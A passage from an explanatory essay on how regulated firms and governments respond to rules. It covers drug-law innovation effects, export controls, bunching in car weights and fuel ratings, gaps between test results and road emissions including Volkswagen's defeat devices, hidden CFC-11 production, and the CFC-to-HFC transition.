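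Peltzman had no comparison group, so he used a statistical model of drug introductions before 1962 to forecast how many drugs would have been introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay by critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the model predicted 41 new entities a year, and about 60 percent of those never appeared. He concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them.

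Peltzman's forecast is right only if nothing else changed after 1962. Thalidomide alone had probably made companies and doctors more cautious, and the discoveries that followed the first antibiotics may have been running out. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the United States, so the law seems to explain part of the decline, though less than his forecast implies.

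Critics also objected that his count gave a useless medicine the same weight as a cure. New combinations of existing drugs fell from about 298 a year to 94, and Congress may have wanted many of them gone. A 1977 essay, available from the Cato Institute, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers and their advisers gave to attempts to evaluate the 1962 law.

The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of whether patients gain. *Peltzman Revisited* estimated that easing the rules on generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines, discouraged innovation but lowered prices enough to more than make up for it.

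The drug law and the ozone treaty might have had opposite effects because the treaty made the old product costly and left companies free to sell many replacements, while the 1962 amendments raised the cost of every new drug, including any that would have replaced a bad one.

Some later evidence fits this explanation. In *Find and Replace*, Krieger, Li and Thakor (2022) studied companies whose approved drugs received an FDA safety warning. A warning isn't a ban, but it damages an existing product without affecting the company's next one. The affected companies increased their research spending, mainly by buying projects from outside, and the purchases were concentrated among companies with few promising drugs of their own. Buying an existing project doesn't add to the number of inventions, although a reliable market for such projects may encourage other firms to start them.

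After the FDA rejects a new drug, companies seem to become less likely to invest in other, unrelated drugs, and they disproportionately end riskier and more novel projects, according to a commentary in Pharmaceutical Executive (2026).

### An export rule that spurred its targets

Governments that set a constraint sometimes do not want anyone to invent a substitute. In June 2007 the United States required exporters to get a licence before selling certain goods to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them for military purposes. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties, so they avoided risky sales even though the rule did not ban them outright.

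*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an unusually good comparison group. The draft rule listed 77 categories of goods, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

The controlled firms' imports of these goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other suppliers did not fill the gap. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents on technology related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent, but patents on other subjects also rose by 41.6 percent, so the firms did more than copy the goods they had lost. Among Chinese companies that made controlled goods and supplied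 the affected firms, related patents rose by 361 percent, though only from about one patent a year for every fifty suppliers to one for every eleven.

Liu and colleagues checked whether firms were simply applying for patents on copied foreign technology. The number of patents granted by the Chinese office also rose, which makes this unlikely. But when they matched each affected firm with a closely similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant while the rise in research spending did not. A method that required complete records for every firm cut the sample sharply, and several results lost significance.

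The comparison group also has a weakness, because officials kept the goods with the most military value on the list, and the Chinese government may have been increasing its support for those technologies. Firms in both groups followed similar trends before 2007, but that doesn't rule out a change in Chinese policy around that time.

The patents also do not show that the rule failed. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and their capital by 5.7 percent. The study does not establish whether the new research replaced the lost goods or made the firms more productive. American officials may have delayed a competitor for several years but made it stronger later, and the controls on AI chips now raise the same trade-off.

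### What the counts miss

The results depend heavily on how researchers find the patents. Of two prominent studies of many industries, one found no correlation between stricter environmental rules and patents, and the other found that patents followed spending on pollution control by about two years. Taylor and colleagues checked the second study against their own collection of patents and found that its categories for industrial air pollution missed almost 94 percent of the patents on sulphur dioxide.

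Patents also vary enormously in value, and a patent that mentions a substitute may have little to do with replacing the banned product. The most cited patent in Dugoua's collection was for an asthma inhaler. When she gave more weight to heavily cited patents, the treaty's effect remained. Lee and colleagues could not check whether carmakers had funded their exhaust research by cutting other projects.

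Even a perfect count would give patents on the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs the same weight as patents on harmless substitutes. Patent counts also don't measure cheating, because companies don't patent secret CFC production, and a carmaker can file patents on cleaner engines while it programs its cars to pass emissions tests fraudulently.

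## Studies of products that sit just inside a legal limit

Patent counts measure what firms tried to invent. Other researchers look at the products firms sold and count how many sit right at a legal limit. Theory predicts that products will collect on the lenient side of a notch, and *bunching analysis* measures how many do.

Suppose anyone who owns a boat longer than 10 metres needs a licence. A researcher sorts boat models by length into groups 10 centimetres wide. She finds about 40 models in most groups, but 130 in the group that ends at 10 metres. She fits a smooth curve to the other groups, which predicts 40 models in the group at the limit too. The excess of 90 models is her first estimate of the response to the rule. Those 90 models presumably began as longer boats that builders shortened, so she raises the curve above 10 metres until it covers the same total number of models as the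 real data. She then uses the gap between the raised curve and the real counts to estimate how many models are missing at each length, and so how much length the average builder cut.

Economists developed this method to study taxpayers whose incomes cluster where the tax rate changes. It uses products away from the limit as the comparison, so it doesn't need a separate group like the air pollutants in Dugoua's study of the ozone treaty. But it assumes that product counts would follow a smooth curve without the rule, which isn't always true. Boat builders like round numbers, for example, so some boats would be exactly 10 metres long even without the rule. The best check is whether the cluster moves when the government moves the limit.

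### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy targets loosen in steps as a car gets heavier. Under the older of two recent standards, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for one at 1,520. Each manufacturer had to meet the average target of the cars it sold, so adding a little weight to move one model into the next weight class lowered the requirement for its whole fleet.

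Ito and Sallee sorted every new car configuration on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 a year, into 10-kilogram weight groups. From 2001 to 2008, the group at 1,520 kilograms held about 390 configurations, compared with the 104 or so that their curve predicted. The group at 2,020 kilograms held 8.5 times as many as expected. The excess appeared in only one group at each step, so carmakers could evidently control weight very precisely.

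In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with more steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. A preference for round numbers wouldn't explain the timing or location of that shift, so it is strong evidence that carmakers were responding to the rule.

Carmakers added weight to 10 percent of Japanese vehicles, according to a University of Chicago press release on the published version of Ito and Sallee's study (High, 2018). Those vehicles gained 110 kilograms on average, or about a tenth of their weight. These estimates are probably conservative, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up by more than one step.

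The added weight worked against the rule's purpose, since heavier cars burn more fuel. It also made the cars more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. In their 2014 working paper, Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of that danger alone. Earlier research had found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. At $9.3 million per life, an extra 110 kilograms costs about $2,000 per car. For a tenth of the 5 million cars sold in Japan each year, that is about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

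This figure is rough, and an earlier draft from the same year put the loss at about $700 million. The 10 percent is also a share of configurations rather than sales, so the loss would be smaller if the heavier models sold poorly.

Ito and Sallee simulated the cost of improving fuel economy under three rules. A standard that adjusted the target for weight cost less than a flat standard that every maker had to meet alone, but twice as much as a flat standard with credit trading. In a 2015 version of the paper, distortions in vehicle weight accounted for 30 percent of the weight-based rule's total cost.

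Some cars also became more fuel-efficient. From 2009, buyers received a subsidy of about $1,000 for any model that met the 2015 target early, so each model had to qualify on its own rather than as part of a fleet. Ito and Sallee compared the 2008 and 2012 versions of the same models. Most of those that qualified had become both heavier and more fuel-efficient, and they usually met the target only narrowly. The redesigns therefore improved fuel economy while also making the target easier to meet by adding weight, but a chart of weights would show only the added weight.

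### American cars, trucks and fuel credits

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which began in 1980, charges manufacturers for passenger cars with poor fuel economy. The tax drops at 13.5 miles per gallon, again at 14.5 and so on, until it disappears at 22.5. Although it doesn't ban any cars, these steps give carmakers a reason to design cars that just reach a threshold, much as a legal limit does.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their cars' fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment. Without the US Gas Guzzler Tax, ratings ending in .4 should be about as common as ratings ending in .5. But among the 1,477 vehicles subject to the tax, far more had ratings ending in .5 or .6 than in .3 or .4. They found similar behaviour around the fuel-economy labels that the law requires on new cars.

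According to Sallee's (2010) review, *The Taxation of Fuel Economy*, engineers can gain 0.1 or 0.2 miles per gallon within a few months by fitting lighter parts, a spoiler, a panel under the body or different tyres. These changes probably save a little fuel. However, Sallee reports an estimate that the net loss from this tweaking was three times as large as the gain that a smooth, ideal tax would have brought. The cluster of ratings alone can't show whether the changes saved fuel, because it would look the same if the engineers had improved only the test result.

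A date can work like a numerical limit. On 1 January 2006, a US tax credit of up to $3,150 for hybrid car buyers replaced a deduction worth $500 to $700. Congress had passed the change the previous August, and Sallee found that hybrid sales shifted from December into January. Comparing the two months would therefore overstate how much the credit increased hybrid sales. Canada announced a similar scheme without warning and saw no such shift, though carmakers complained that they were unprepared. Advance notice of a ban may likewise give customers time to stock up.

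Carmakers avoided the tax on a larger scale by selling vehicles it did not cover. The Gas Guzzler Tax applies only to passenger cars, and the separate US standard for each manufacturer's average fuel economy is less strict for light trucks. In practice, regulators count a vehicle as a truck if it is built on a truck chassis and has features such as four-wheel drive, a flat bed or high ground clearance. Minivans, sport utility vehicles and some Subaru station wagons qualified. Light trucks grew from about 10 percent of the personal vehicle market in 1978 to about half by 2010.

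Light trucks, which are exempt from the US gas guzzler tax, almost completely replaced passenger cars rated between 20 and 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax therefore looks more successful if only passenger cars are counted, because cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon had almost disappeared by 2004. Some of this shift might have happened anyway, since families may have preferred minivans to station wagons. Sallee presents the relabelling of cars as trucks as one explanation that fits the pattern, but there is no comparable market without the truck exemption to test it against.

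Under another loophole in the average standard, regulators credited cars that could run on E85, a mostly ethanol fuel, with far better mileage than they achieved. Carmakers added this ability cheaply, but drivers rarely used it. Public Citizen, a consumer campaign group, cites a 2002 US Department of Transportation report that found these vehicles ran on gasoline more than 99 percent of the time. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports survey evidence that 75 percent of owners didn't know their vehicle could use E85. It also reports that 87 percent of the vehicles were sold in states where at most 1 percent of filling stations carried the fuel.

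Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used this loophole to estimate the cost of genuine compliance. A profit-maximising carmaker will use the loophole until another unit of credit costs as much as a real improvement in fuel economy. The cost of using the loophole is observable, so researchers can use it to infer the cost of the improvement, which carmakers keep private. They estimated that raising the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle.

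If that is right, redesign was cheap, but firms used the loophole because it cost even less for many vehicles. But the estimate covers only a small tightening of the standard, and a much stricter one could have cost far more per mile.

### Thicker plastic bags

Manufacturers could also meet California's minimum thickness of 2.25 mils for reusable bags by adding material. A bag of that thickness contains four and a half times as much plastic as a 0.5-mil bag of the same size, so a customer who used it only once threw away much more plastic than before.

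The evidence that the law had failed came from the weight of discarded bags. Someone who saw only a chart of checkout bags by thickness might think the law had worked, since the chart would presumably show a cluster at 2.25 mils, and every bag in that cluster met the legal definition of reusable.

Legislators could have raised the minimum thickness, but stores might then have handed out even thicker plastic bags. Under the paper-only rule they chose instead, manufacturers can't comply by making plastic bags slightly thicker. This doesn't show that paper bags do less harm overall.

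### Chinese cities under a blue sky

City governments have also had pollution thresholds to meet. China has published a daily air pollution index for major cities since 2000, and counts a day with an index of 100 or less as a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city needed at least 80 percent blue-sky days in a year, among other criteria, to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city". China raised the requirement to 85 percent in 2007 and also used the index to evaluate local officials.

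*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* reports a sharp break at the blue-sky cutoff in official readings from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. In Chengdu, an extreme case, the environmental consultant Steven Andrews found that 52 days in 2007 fell just under the cutoff and none fell just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) tested daily readings from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break in about half of the cities' records of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) covered 111 cities and estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days it reported each year.

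A city could produce such a break by actually reducing pollution. Officials who expected a reading of 103 could, for example, close a few factories for the day. Ghanem and Zhang therefore also examined when the suspicious readings occurred, and found that they tended to fall on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect. A city that had really cut pollution would have no reason to do so on those days in particular, so the timing points to false reporting.

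The Japanese cars actually became heavier, and the carmakers' avoidance was lawful. If Chinese officials invented air-quality readings, however, that was evasion, and the air on days falsely reported as blue-sky days was as dirty as before.

### Responses away from the line

Adding 110 kilograms to one car in ten raises the average weight by only 11 kilograms, but the average configuration on sale in Japan went from 1,241 kilograms in 2001 to 1,477 in 2013. Engines also grew over this period, and buyers may have wanted bigger cars. The fuel-economy rules could have contributed too, though bunching analysis can't show whether they did. If a rule led manufacturers to make every car 50 kilograms lighter, the whole distribution and the fitted curve would shift together, leaving no excess to measure.

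Ito and Sallee describe their curve as the distribution that a flat standard with an equally strong incentive would have produced, so it does not represent a Japan without fuel-economy rules. Carmakers facing a flat standard might have made their whole range lighter to save fuel. The clusters therefore show how much weight the steps added, but not how much the standard as a whole changed Japanese cars.

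The method is also of little use when a rule has no steps. The American fuel-economy standard now loosens smoothly as the area between a vehicle's tyres grows, and Europe's carbon dioxide limit makes a similar allowance for weight. Smooth rules give every carmaker some reason to make every vehicle a little larger or heavier, but vehicles don't cluster at any particular size or weight. Ito and Sallee cite an engineering study that predicted a substantial increase in vehicle size under the American rule. A government that replaces steps with a slope may therefore remove the clustering that reveals gaming while the gaming continues.

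Firms can also respond by moving. The US Clean Air Act restricts industry in counties that exceed pollution limits but exempts small firms. Ito and Sallee cite research that found no evidence of firms staying small to avoid the restrictions. Firms located in unregulated counties instead, so an analyst who looked only for a cluster of small firms would have concluded that the rule had little effect. By contrast, some livestock farms shrank to stay under a size threshold in federal rules.

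Bunching analysis also needs a lot of products, because a smooth curve fitted to a handful of points is unreliable. Japan's car market had more than a thousand configurations a year. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so anyone studying chips built just under US export limits has to compare individual designs with the text of the rule.

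## Measurements that compare official tests with real conditions

Bunching analysis uses the ratings that firms report and the designs they sell, so it can't show how a product performs after someone buys it. Researchers can check this directly by measuring the regulated quantity where the firm doesn't expect a test and comparing the result with the official figure.

Even without cheating, test results differ from real use. Europe's old laboratory test ran cars with the air conditioning off, for example, so most cars burned more fuel on the road. A growing gap matters more. Suppose a carmaker's official average falls from 160 to 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre while its cars' road emissions fall from 180 to 165. The gap widens from 20 grams to 35, and half of the 30-gram official improvement appears only in the test.

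### Fuel cards and the European carbon dioxide limit

When the European Union announced its limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2007, the average new car emitted 16 grams more than that. The penalty for staying at that level was 1,280 euros per car, made up of 5, 15 and 25 euros for the first three grams over the limit and 95 euros for each of the other 13.

The limit also rose by 4.6 grams for every extra 100 kilograms of weight. A typical sport utility vehicle of 1,650 kilograms therefore had a target of about 143 grams, and a compact car of 1,250 kilograms had a target of about 124 grams. This gave carmakers a reason to add weight, as in Japan, but Reynaert found that the average new car gained only 9 kilograms between 2007 and 2011.

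Carmakers had the cheaper option of preparing the car for the test. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) describe how carmakers removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. The rules didn't expressly forbid any of this. Carmakers also paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests, an arrangement that economists have examined in field experiments with auditors.

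To measure the cars' fuel consumption on the road, Reynaert and Sallee used records that carmakers did not have in mind when they designed the cars. The records came from Travelcard, a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards to employers. Each time a driver fills up, the system records the litres and the driver types in the odometer reading. The average fill-up was 45 litres after 671 kilometres, or about 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers.

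Cars released in 1998 used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than in the test, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 percent more. The gap began to grow quickly around the time of the 2007 announcement, and it grew for all ten brands with the most data. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in official ratings since then was false.

The sample of drivers is an obvious weakness, since most used company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel. They may have driven harder than other people, but that would have inflated the gap in every year, so it can't explain why the gap grew. People with more efficient cars may also drive less carefully because fuel costs them less. If so, the gap should have grown faster among diesels, which use about 30 percent less energy than petrol cars, but it didn't.

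It is harder to say which policy caused the gap, because France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands all began to base car taxes on the same official ratings between 2008 and 2010. Carmakers were clearly responding to rewards for a low rating, but the data don't show how much of the response was to the EU limit and how much to the national taxes.

Reynaert used the road data to separate real engineering from gaming. After allowing for changes in size and power, he found that official emissions improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster after 2007 than before, while road emissions improved only about 0.7 points faster. He therefore estimates that roughly 30 percent of the extra official improvement (0.7 divided by 2.4) was real and the other 70 percent was gaming. The split is approximate because the road figures cover only about a quarter of the car variants in his data.

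His best-known result, that the limit cut real emissions by about 5 percent against a target of 18 percent, comes from a simulated car market, not a measurement. The model assumes that 70 percent of every improvement is gaming, so the 5 percent estimate depends on that share being right.

### Would a flat limit have worked better?

Reynaert also simulated a flat limit of 130 grams for every carmaker, whatever its cars weighed. Real emissions fell by about 11 percent, more than twice as much as under the weight-based limit. His explanation is that a weight-based limit leaves few cars below their target, so a firm gains little by cutting the price of its small cars to sell more of them. Under a flat limit, many small cars fall well below 130 grams, and selling more of them becomes a cheap way to comply. Fiat, which made mostly small cars, would have met the flat limit without changing anything.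 The French and Italian governments wanted a flat limit, while Germany, whose firms make heavier cars, lobbied for an allowance that rose steeply with weight.

The flat-limit simulation assumes that nobody games the test. When Reynaert simulated the weight-based limit under the same assumption, emissions fell by 12.6 percent, slightly more than under the flat limit. This suggests that the absence of gaming mattered far more than the shape of the limit. A flat limit might still have reduced the temptation to game the test, but the simulation doesn't measure that effect.

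Better enforcement would have made cars more expensive, because gaming the tests costs a carmaker less than improving its engines, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers. In the published version of their study, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) concluded that buyers gained on balance, even when they believed the false ratings. People who would have benefited from lower emissions lost out.

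### After Europe changed the test

From 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving. Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use. According to the European Commission, national authorities must check official values by testing cars already on the road.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. Under the old test, road emissions exceeded the official figure by 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 percent for those registered in 2016. Under the new test, the gap was 18 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2023. The reform therefore roughly halved the gap, though the meter data cover less than a fifth of the cars registered in 2023.

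Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions fell by 28 percent and estimated road emissions by 15 percent. Among cars with engines, official emissions fell by 16 percent and road emissions by 1 percent. Almost all of the real reduction came because the rule led carmakers to sell battery electric cars, which have no exhaust emissions to misreport.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge, show the largest gap between official and real emissions. Their official rating depends on the *utility factor*, the share of driving that regulators assume is electric. Many owners rarely charge their cars, and Díaz and colleagues found that the average plug-in hybrid registered in 2023 emitted about five times its official figure. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, a campaign group's analysis of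 newer readings from 220,000 cars, puts their road emissions at 145 grams per kilometre, against 169 for conventional cars. Because the error is in the formula, carmakers can lower their average official emissions by selling more plug-in hybrids, without tampering with a test.

The Commission planned to correct the utility factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed waiting until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states or the European Parliament may still object. The Commission argues that the delay rewards longer electric ranges, but a longer range cuts emissions only if the owner plugs the car in. The delay would also create a new notch, because a car with a range of 79 kilometres would lose the understated emissions rating that a car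 with a range of 80 would keep.

### Engines that recognised the test

A *defeat device* makes a car behave differently during a test, whereas taping a seam makes the test car different from the cars in the showroom. The American exhaust limits that brought in the catalytic converter relied on a fixed laboratory cycle, and once engines had computers, engineers could program them to recognise the cycle.

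The first large case involved heavy diesel truck engines. In October 1998, Caterpillar, Cummins, Volvo and four other manufacturers agreed to a settlement with the US government worth about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties. Software in about 1.3 million engines changed the timing of fuel injection during steady highway driving, which saved fuel but raised emissions of nitrogen oxides to as much as three times the legal limit. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. The settlement required the companies to test engines on the road, and engineers at West Virginia University built portable equipment for these tests.

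Volkswagen did something similar a decade later. According to the EPA's 2015 notice to the company, the cars' software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. Steering was a useful signal because a car in a laboratory test stands on rollers and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, which saved fuel and reduced wear on the exhaust filter.

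The ICCT expected to show Europeans that clean diesels were possible when it hired the West Virginia engineers to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The engineers carried their measuring equipment in the boot and drove one car about 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in a California state laboratory. The BMW's results show that a diesel car with its equipment could meet the limit on those roads.

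After road measurements raised suspicions, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulators tested repaired cars the following spring and found that they still polluted too much. They and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models, which led the company to admit in September 2015 what it had done. It said 11 million vehicles were affected, according to Sharecast's *Court rules Volkswagen guilty of installation of unlawful 'defeat devices'*.

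Studies have estimated the harm to health in two ways. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett and colleagues, 2015) used an air-pollution model to estimate that the excess emissions caused about 59 early deaths in the United States, though nobody could identify those deaths individually. *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2022) used health records to compare American counties where many of the cheating cars were registered with counties that had few. Where the cars raised exhaust pollution by 10 percent, low birth weight became 1.9 percent more common and acute asthma attacks among children 8 percent more common. This is better evidence than most comparisons of polluted and unpolluted places because buyers believed the cars were clean, and so probably didn't cluster in places that were already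 unhealthy.

### What the courts count as a defeat device

The English High Court ruled in 2020, in a case brought by 90,000 owners, that Volkswagen's software was a defeat device, according to Auto Express' *VW emissions scandal*. Volkswagen settled the litigation in 2022. A court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025.

Other carmakers have done better in court. About 1.6 million people sued a range of manufacturers in England, and the High Court took Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan as test cases. The judge rejected most of the allegations in July 2026 (*Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, 2026). Both sides accepted that the cars didn't have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory, so the owners had to prove more than high emissions on the road. The judge held that a defeat device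 must sense that a test is under way, and that its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test than on the road.

Two devices failed that test. One adjusted the coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars until an update removed the device in December 2015, and the other controlled fuel injection in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals. The court set a further trial on remedies for October 2026. The ruling also affects similar claims against nine other carmakers, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*.

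The judge also considered a broader definition, under which a device could be unlawful because it weakened the emission controls in normal driving. Most of the allegations would still have failed, but she would have found defeat devices in cars from every test-case manufacturer. The number of firms that cheated therefore depends partly on a legal definition, which road testing cannot settle. She was also sceptical of the measurements, and found that no method of isolating one setting's effect on emissions was entirely satisfactory. A road test can show that a car pollutes more than its rating suggests, but engineers still have to find the cause in the software.

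### The untested side of the car

Carmakers can also game tests through the structure of a car's body. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, began a crash test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars did badly at first, and carmakers strengthened their structures.

In 2016 the IIHS crashed the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating of "good" for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned "good" on the passenger's side too. Four would have rated "acceptable", the Nissan Rogue "marginal" and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". The passenger's side of the RAV4 caved in much further than the driver's side had, and its door opened.

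The rating wasn't quite a hard constraint, since no law required a good one, and strengthening the driver's side first wasn't clearly gaming the test. Every car has a driver and many have no front passenger, so protecting the driver first saves more lives. The IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. Drivers were safer, whereas buyers of the European cars got little from the improved rating. But a customer who saw the "good" rating couldn't know that it applied only to the driver's side. The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, which gave carmakers a reason to strengthen it.

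### Days when nobody was measuring

Under the US Clean Air Act, many particle monitors collect a sample only once every six days. The EPA publishes the schedule in advance, so polluters who want cleaner readings know which days to cut emissions.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite estimates of particle levels, based on how the air scatters light, to compare monitored days with the other five days of each six-day cycle. Particle pollution around the monitors was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and traffic and working hours follow a seven-day one, so there is little besides the monitoring schedule to explain the difference.

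The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more public air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. Unlike the suspect readings from Chinese cities, the American readings were accurate for the days they covered, but they were misleading about the year as a whole. The average effect, 1.6 percent, is small and would change an area's legal status only where the area was already close to the limit.

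### Illegal production of CFC-11

From 2010, the Montreal Protocol banned the production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Countries reported producing almost none after that. CFC-11 takes decades to break down and still leaks from old foam, so its concentration in the air should have fallen at a rate scientists could predict.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. For this to happen, annual emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

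Air samples from one mountain in Hawaii can't show which factory a gas came from. Rigby and colleagues (2019) combined weather models with readings from stations in South Korea and Japan that often receive wind from China. They traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, possibly more. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had sent investigators to talk to Chinese foam makers, and several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

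The Chinese government inspected factories and tightened enforcement. In 2021 two teams of atmospheric scientists reported that by 2019 emissions, both globally and from eastern China, had fallen to about their level before the rise. The instruments that had detected the violation also confirmed its end, which factory inspections alone could hardly have done. But the illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. The stations also couldn't locate the source of the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

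### What nobody measures

All these cases came to light because someone had an independent measurement, often made for another purpose. A Dutch company kept fuel records for billing, and atmospheric chemists were tracking the recovery of the ozone layer. Rules about things that leave no such record may be gamed just as much, or not at all.

Researchers therefore can't use these studies to estimate how often firms game rules in general. Two of the three cars in the West Virginia test had defeat devices, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of diesel cars did. The fuel-card study is more representative because it covers most models sold in the Netherlands, but it still covers only one industry and one test. Researchers are also more likely to look where they suspect a problem, and a measurement that agrees with the official figure rarely makes news.

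A surprise test also works only once. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added an official road test for nitrogen oxides, and carmakers now know about it when they design their engines. Continuous measurement avoids this problem because there is no separate test to prepare for. The fuel meters in new European cars come close to continuous measurement. Their weakness is that carmakers collect much of the data themselves and pass it on to the Commission.

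## Case histories of replacements for banned chemicals and withdrawn medicines

Researchers who write case histories follow a replacement, sometimes for decades, to find out whether it caused harm, including harm unrelated to the reason for the ban. Road tests and air samples can show whether firms obeyed a rule, but not what they sold instead.

### From CFCs to HFCs

Manufacturers replaced CFCs with two families of gases. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, which destroys ozone, but most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015) describes refrigerator makers in Thailand that adopted both in the early 1990s, using an HCFC to make the insulating foam and HFC-134a as the coolant.

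Chemists compare such gases with two numbers. Ozone depletion potential is the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential is the warming a kilogram causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. These values come from UNEP OzonAction's *Introduction to the Kigali Amendment*:

| Gas | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential |
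| --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | 4 |

A refrigerator that leaks 100 grams of CFC-12 warms the climate as much as about 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide would, while the same leak of HFC-134a is equivalent to about 140 kilograms. Kilogram for kilogram, the replacement was better for both the ozone layer and the climate. But HFC use was growing, mostly for air conditioning and refrigeration in developing countries. The EPA projected that HFC emissions would rise nearly twentyfold in the coming decades and cancel much of the climate benefit of phasing out ozone-depleting gases.

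The ozone layer is recovering. Atmospheric scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

Governments addressed the warming in October 2016 through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires cuts of 80 to 85 percent in the production and use of HFCs by the late 2040s (Mongabay, *The HFC challenge*, 2021). The amendment weights each gas by its global warming potential, so a country that replaces HFC-404A (3,922) with the same amount of HFC-32 (675) uses about a sixth as much of its allowance. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024 (UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026). By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026).

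The correction took 29 years, although HFC-134a was already known. DuPont had identified it as a CFC replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. But if negotiators had ruled out HFCs in 1987 because of their warming effect, refrigerator makers might have kept using CFCs for longer, which were also worse for the climate.

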